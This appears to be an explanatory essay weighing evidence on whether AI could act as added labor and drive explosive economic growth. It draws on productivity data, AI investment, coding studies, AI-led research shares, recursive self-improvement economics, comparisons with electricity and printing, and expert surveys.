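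The Indeed Hiring Lab offers a simpler explanation for much of the recent productivity growth. Companies hired heavily in 2022 and output per hour fell, then productivity recovered as new workers became useful and hiring slowed. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only about 0.5% a year since 2019, so the growth must have come mostly from other industries. That is consistent with AI helping office workers, but also with a rebound from the hiring surge.

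A small effect of AI could easily go undetected in data this noisy. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario raises output by only 1.6% by 2030, which would be almost impossible to see. The figures are much better evidence against AI already adding labor on a large scale than against a small effect.

### Spending on data centers and use by firms

Spending on AI infrastructure is rising quickly, which is one of the signs we would expect if AI were acting as added labor. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77% more that year than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Two of them raised their plans further during the summer. The total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centers account for most of the increase.

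In a growth model, investment grows this much faster than output when owners can multiply labor. Companies would also invest this way if they merely expected to be able to multiply labor, or feared falling behind a competitor.

Erdil and Besiroglu's cost estimate can be used to check whether the chips are already doing the work of people. If half of the $410 billion spent in 2025 went to AI chips, and $15,000 of chips could do one person's work, that spending would have added almost 14 million AI workers, equal to about 8% of the American workforce. With labor earning 65% of income, the added workers alone would have raised output by about 5%, and the gain would have been larger once they had equipment. The growth figures show no increase like this. The companies use many chips to train models rather than to do work for customers, and some of the output goes to other countries. Still, the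 simplest conclusion is that a chip with the brain's estimated computing power doesn't yet do a person's job.

AI use is growing more slowly than spending on it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau survey. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for one task the same as a firm that uses it everywhere. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Managers reported these effects themselves and may not know how much of a change in profit came from AI.

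### From more code to more software

Programming is a good place to look for added labor because AI is good at it and programmers leave detailed records of their work. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Weak links can account for a gap of this size. Suppose that AI speeds up only the coding, and that coding and the other work in a release, such as choosing features, testing and fixing faults, are complements. If coding becomes 2.8 times as productive and releases rise by 30%, coding must have been about half of the work at a σ of 0.3, or a little over a third at a σ of 0.5. Both shares are plausible. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 35% to 56%, unless programmers moved into the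 other tasks or AI could do them too.

A company could assign new hires to all of this work, but AI in this study mainly multiplied output in one part of it, as the spinning jenny did in cloth making.

Downloads may have stayed flat because people have only so much time for new apps. Even a company with unlimited programmers might find few buyers. Some of the extra releases may also have been minor, and good ones can take years to find users. Coding activity is a loose measure of work, since an AI system can write many lines of code where a person would write a few. The 180% therefore probably overestimates how much useful programming AI added. If so, coding's share of the work would have to be larger to explain the 30%.

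### The gap for young workers

If AI is replacing workers, the effect may appear first among young people in exposed jobs, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anybody, and beginners often do the routine work that AI does well. In a 2026 update to their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The first version, published in August 2025, used payroll records from the company ADP and found a relative decline of 13%.

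Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused. The 2025 version compared workers within the same firm, which rules out the possibility that exposed firms were doing badly, but not changes that affected particular occupations across all firms. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI. This makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT or higher interest rates caused a fall in hiring that began in late 2022.

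The widening of the gap since 2025 fits the AI explanation better, because the hiring boom is further in the past. But a relative gap doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared, because it also grows when peers in other jobs do well. The updated paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement." In the earlier version, employment of older workers in the same occupations held up, which suggests that AI replaced some of what beginners do but not what experience adds.

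### How much of AI research does AI do?

Substitution in AI research would matter more than in any other field of similar size, because better AI could then help build still better AI. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

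OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern." The company defines this as a system that, with people setting the priorities, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

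The laboratories also say that they have not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Jones and Tonetti's formula would not predict one at the current level of automation. This assumes that Anthropic's 26% is the share of research effort that AI has taken over and, generously, that AI does this work at no cost. If the researchers who did that work move to the remaining tasks, the formula multiplies research by about 1.5 at a σ of 0.3 and by 1.8 at a σ of 0.5. If they don't move, research rises by only 14% to 35%. Even if they all moved, AI would have to take over 29% to 38% of research effort to double research.

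The reported share rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months, so it could pass that range soon. But the figure counts work that Claude leads and people check, so the true saving is smaller than calculated here. The companies have a commercial interest in the results, and nobody outside them has access to the same records.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and co-authors, notes that almost every technology has contributed to its own improvement. The paper therefore examines when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems alone are enough to speed up AI progress, without growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

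Fully automating AI research is not enough on its own for this, though some writers have treated it as enough. New ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In simple models like the paper's, the outcome also depends on how strongly research responds to better AI and how strongly AI responds to more research.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that AI systems that are 1% better do 1% more of it. With the estimate of 0.32 for the American economy, that extra research would eventually improve AI by another 0.32%, which would lead to another 0.1%, and so on. The gains, including the initial 1%, would add up to 1.47%, and then the process would stop. The acceleration sustains itself only if each round is larger than the one before, which requires 1% more research to improve AI by more than 1%.

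Returns to research could be higher in AI than in the whole economy, because a laboratory can test some new ideas in hours. But many experiments need a lot of computing, so better AI researchers who share the same chips may spend much of their time waiting. In that case, AI that is 1% better would add less than 1% to research, and the returns would have to be higher still.

The definition is also stricter than the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, in which a richer economy builds more machines. Even if the AI industry's feedback were too weak to sustain itself, the industry could still accelerate if its customers' spending paid for more chips. The effects of feedback and added chips are hard to separate in current data, because the leading laboratories have been adding chips while AI has taken on more of their research.

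## Are earlier technologies the right comparison for AI?

Current data can't show whether AI will act as added labor, so much of the debate relies on comparisons with earlier technologies. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet changed how people live and work, but American income per person still grew by about 2% a year after all of them. That record is very little evidence about what would happen if machines could do every task, because no economy has ever had such machines. It is better evidence about whether machines will reach that point, and how quickly.

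### The argument from precedent

Enthusiasts for each of these technologies reasonably expected it to transform growth. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle imagines a monk copying books by hand in 1450. An illuminated manuscript took about two years to make, and Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were making millions of books a year. The monk might well have predicted that printing would become the main source of economic growth, and somebody in the 1880s might have predicted the same of electricity. Both technologies reshaped society, but electricity generation is now about 2% of British output and printing 0.5%, and Coyle argues that neither drives growth any longer.

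Lighting is an extreme case. Coyle cites Nordhaus's estimate that between the middle of the nineteenth century and the late twentieth, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second, a gain of more than 20,000-fold. People bought far more light, but they spent most of the savings on other things, whose prices had not fallen as far.

Fast growth has not closely followed dramatic inventions either. Krugman (2026) points out in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that radical new technologies did not drive the productivity boom after the Second World War. The boom that information technology did bring lasted only about ten years. Coyle credits the spread of broadband with adding about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. But few homes had broadband then, and other computing equipment probably accounted for much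 of that gain.

On this view, a forecaster who watches AI write software and predicts 30% growth makes the same mistake as the monk. The forecaster extrapolates from one kind of work to the whole economy, even though that work will become a smaller part of the economy as machines get better at it.

The argument from precedent depends on where the list of technologies begins. None since 1870 has raised the trend growth rate, but a list that starts a century earlier includes the Industrial Revolution, which did. A skeptic in 1750 could have concluded from windmills, printing and ocean-going ships that new technology does not make incomes grow steadily, and would have been proved wrong within about a century. Davidson finds that a simple curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BC reaches infinity by 2047, while extending the trend of the last 150 years gives continued growth of 2%. He trusts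 the recent data more for the near future and gives the longer series more weight for more distant dates. Without a theory of why growth changed, he thinks 120 years of steady growth is too little to rule out another increase in the growth rate. Anyone who argues from precedent therefore needs a reason to compare AI only with technologies since 1870.

### "AI as normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because powerful technologies reach the economy through a series of slow steps. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit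 them. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better method does little to speed up the later ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving quickly. They therefore say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints hold up the rest. In law, where each side's productivity gains push the other to do more, extra output may not benefit society much.

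Narayanan and Kapoor draw some of their evidence from how people use AI. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and by 2026 two in five of the largest companies were scaling up AI agents. But the wider economy still looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whose work many people had expected AI to take over.

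Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities, describe what they consider the median outcome, and say they don't know what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe. Their main claim is that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it, which gives society time to respond. Somebody could accept this claim and still think growth would explode once machines could do everything. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even self-improving AI would not escape the bottlenecks outside it, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He still expected no single laboratory milestone to put everybody out of work.

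### Why labor might be different

Erdil and Besiroglu focus on labor rather than on the technology. Electricity, cars and computers gave the economy better machines, but investors could already buy more machines. Labor earns about two thirds of income and is the one major input that investment could not multiply. A technology that let investment multiply labor would remove the limit that kept all the earlier ones from raising the growth trend, so it would belong in a different class even if its early years looked ordinary.

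The semi-endogenous growth theory that Erdil and Besiroglu favor can explain both why growth once accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. It also fits the fact that the fastest long-run growth on record, about 3% a year, is close to the fastest population growth. On this theory, the steady growth that skeptics cite is what we should expect from an economy that can't invest in more workers. These patterns are only moderately strong evidence for the theory, because economists knew about them when they built it. Erdil and Besiroglu also give some weight to rival accounts, in which institutions matter more than the number of people.

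In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI will transform cognitive work as earlier machines transformed mechanical work. But after machines took over muscle work, people could move to work that used their brains. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what people will move to if machines take over that work as well. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, since a very different technology could also arrive gradually.

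Skeptics can reasonably reply that nobody has ever seen an economy in the state these models describe. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they are extrapolating economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. On Jones and Tonetti's estimates, automation since 1950 has multiplied each worker's effective labor by six. Under the same formula, automating 99% of tasks, up from 81% today, would multiply it by another 67, and automating the last 1% would make it infinite. Almost all of the predicted acceleration would occur at levels of automation for which there are no data.

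Economists have observed parts of the mechanism separately. In Singapore, capital and labor grew together for decades, and output grew with them. Such evidence makes the prediction reasonable, but it can't rule out new obstacles once machines did the last human tasks.

### Putting numbers on the two claims

If explosive growth requires AI to become a full substitute for human labor, its probability is the chance that AI becomes a full substitute multiplied by the chance that growth then explodes. Historical evidence affects these two probabilities very differently.

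Suppose that, before looking at any history, somebody gives even odds to the claim that full substitution would cause explosive growth. If the claim is false, two centuries of steady growth are what they would expect, with a probability of, say, 95%. If it is true, they would still expect steady growth, because people did essential tasks throughout. Let that probability be 90%. It is a little lower because some versions of the claim, such as Zeira's simple model of automation, imply that growth should have sped up along the way. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how well it predicted the evidence:

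(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49.

Two hundred years of data have moved the estimate from 50% to 49%.

Evidence from earlier technologies can move the estimated chance of full substitution much further. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In one, some essential tasks always need people. In the other, there is no such barrier, and each new wave of technology has a 20% chance of taking over all the remaining work. Before looking at history, the chance that AI does so is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Steam, electricity, cars, computers and the internet have all left work for people. That outcome is certain if there is a barrier and has a probability of 0.8^5, or 33%, if there is none. The chance that there is no barrier therefore falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance that AI takes over all the remaining work falls to about 5%.

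That calculation gives a steam engine the same chance as AI of doing every human job, which is absurd. The table shows how the result changes if earlier machines had a smaller chance and AI's chance, if there is no barrier, stays at 20%. The last column is the chance of full substitution multiplied by the 49% above, except in the first row, which uses the original 50%.

| Chance that each earlier wave had of taking over all work, without a barrier | Chance that there is no barrier | Chance that AI takes over all work | Chance of explosive growth |
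|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at history | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 25% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 44% | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 49% | 9.7% | 4.7% |

The starting figures are invented, so only the differences between the rows matter. If earlier machines were real candidates to replace people at everything, their failure to do so halves the chance of explosive growth. If they never were, their failure hardly matters. For steam and cars, 1% seems too high. Computers are harder to dismiss, since the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. The failure of his prediction is more relevant to AI than the history of engines.

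### The dynamo and the factory

History is more useful for judging how fast a technology spreads. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had so far done so little for productivity, and found a parallel in electric power. Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

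The delay came from the way steam factories worked. One large engine turned shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. The first factories to switch to electricity mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter factories on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

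To get that gain, an owner usually needed a new building, even though the old one still made money. Engineers also had to learn how to design such factories. When productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, the spread of motors accounted statistically for about half of the increase. The timing fits, though the association doesn't prove that motors caused all of that half. The IMF (2025) describes a similar delay for steam, citing Crafts's finding that its gains came only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect.

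Delays like this could keep growth from ever counting as explosive. If machines took over 90% of all work and displaced workers moved into the rest, a 27-fold rise in output would mean growth of 39% a year over ten years, but only 8.6% over forty, about as long as factories took to adopt electricity. Under full substitution, slow adoption would mainly postpone fast growth, because investment could keep output growing after the changeover.

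AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, at least by one rough measure. If use keeps growing at the recent pace in the Census Bureau's survey, half of American firms will use AI within about five years. But the survey counts even the smallest use, whereas the figures for motors measure the share of power they supplied. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI products reach users almost at once, but think this has made adoption only slightly faster, because people still have to change how they work.

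The dynamo is a good comparison for AI as a tool, because firms have to reorganize around both, but a poorer one for AI that can do a whole job. A mill owner did not have to rebuild the mill to hire another weaver, and a company might take on an AI worker just as easily. If AI could do every job, it could also do the planning and engineering that slowed electrification. Firms would still need time to build chips and robots, settle who is liable for mistakes, and decide how far to trust AI workers.

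### Could the survival of human work be a law?

A skeptic might go beyond counting past technologies and claim, as a kind of law, that there will always be tasks for people. That law would need some reason to keep holding, because similar regularities have failed. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased the demand for horses, and an observer in 1900 could have called that a law, but it later stopped holding.

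Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect people to keep some work. As long as machines are limited in number, it makes sense to use them where they outperform people by the most, which leaves the rest to people even if machines could do it better. This protects jobs, though not necessarily good pay. But if machines could do the remaining tasks too, investors could keep adding machines until the shortage of people no longer limited output. Comparative advantage would rule out explosive growth only if machines could not do some essential work at any reasonable cost. The historical record mostly shows that people still have jobs, which does not establish that such work exists.

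Narayanan and Kapoor do suggest that controlling AI might stay essential work, and they expect it to make up a growing part of people's jobs. But they describe this as a prescription as well as a prediction, so it depends on people insisting on it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rules strict enough to prevent explosive growth would generally need lasting global cooperation, despite strong incentives to break them. If oversight did remain essential and took 5% of today's work, output could still rise between 3.6-fold and 72-fold at a σ of 0.3.

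The law has held despite the loss of lamplighters and handloom weavers, so the disappearance of another occupation would be weak evidence against it. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't do any job from 2022 end to end without supervision. If AI could do all the work of a translator or customer support agent unsupervised, that would show it can do some jobs, but not every job.

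If companies invented new kinds of work and gave most of them straight to AI, that would be stronger evidence that AI differs from earlier technologies, because new tasks have so far gone to people first.

The pace of automation is another test of the law. At the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% only near the end of the twenty-second century. A pace several times faster, lasting for a decade and reaching physical work as well as office work, would be strong evidence against the law. If the pace slowed while AI kept improving, that would support the law by suggesting that the last tasks are different in kind.

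Radiologists' rising employment and pay fit the skeptic's view but don't prove it, because handloom weavers also prospered for a generation while machines spun yarn but did not yet weave it.

### Where people stand

The published estimates differ partly because they answer different questions.

| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | 30% | World output growing more than 30% a year this century, if sufficiently advanced AI arrives |
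| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | About even odds | Widespread automation followed by explosive growth, both by 2100 |
| Ajeya Cotra's draft report, cited by Davidson | About 50% by 2050, 80% by 2100 | AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year |
| Survey of experts, cited by Davidson | 90% | Average growth in income per person staying below 5% a year up to 2100 |

Erdil and Besiroglu report Davidson's 30% as the chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives. Their own 50% is the chance that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen. Unless automation is certain, that puts the chance of explosive growth given automation above 50%, so the two estimates are further apart than they appear. Erdil and Besiroglu caution against high confidence in theirs, because several objections are credible and the models are untested in these conditions.

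In the survey, every expert considered growth below 5% at least 90% likely, and their average forecast was 2.1% a year. Average growth below 5% would allow only a short burst of explosive growth, since an economy that grew by 2% for seventy years and then by 30% for ten would average just over 5%. Davidson notes that the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, saw growth figures only for the twentieth century, and were not asked about explosive growth or advanced AI.

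Opinion has shifted since then, though not to a consensus on explosive growth. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) summarizes the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters. Respondents expected significant advances in AI by 2030. In their fastest scenarios, American growth reaches levels not seen since the Second World War, and a smaller share of people work or look for work. That is a wide range, because the American economy grew by more than 15% a year at the height of the war and by about 4% a year in the two decades after it. Jones, whose work stresses weak links, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

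In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'*, they wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The statement gives no probability or growth rate, so people who expect 5% growth and people who expect 30% could both sign it. Korinek, one of its organizers, who is on leave at Anthropic, said steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. His contrast assumes that AI will spread much faster than the dynamo did.

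Anthropic's Jack Clark went further in a lecture at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He wrote in the introduction to the published version (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity." He describes himself as both a narrator of AI's development and one of the people behind it.

In an article published on 3 December, Coyle objects that almost all economic studies of AI look at how much more people could produce, and few ask what the extra output would be for. She argues that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, so growth depends on problems that people still want solved, and a solved problem stops contributing to it. If AI made much cognitive work cheap and plentiful, that work's share of the economy would shrink, as electricity's did. She expects value to shift toward human relationships and trust, and perhaps handmade things.

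This objection is strong against forecasts that treat AI as one more fast-growing industry, but weaker against forecasts that AI will replace all human labor. When lighting became cheap, people spent the savings on services such as teaching and medical care, which electricity could not provide by itself. An AI that could do all human work could also provide whatever people wanted next, unless they specifically wanted it from a person or it required something scarce, such as land. Much of the argument therefore depends on Coyle's prediction about relationships.

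Her point about solved problems also matters for the definition of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu base theirs on the output that statistical agencies would measure, and a product that becomes almost free soon adds little to that figure. AI could therefore make many things nearly free and greatly improve people's lives without meeting their definition.
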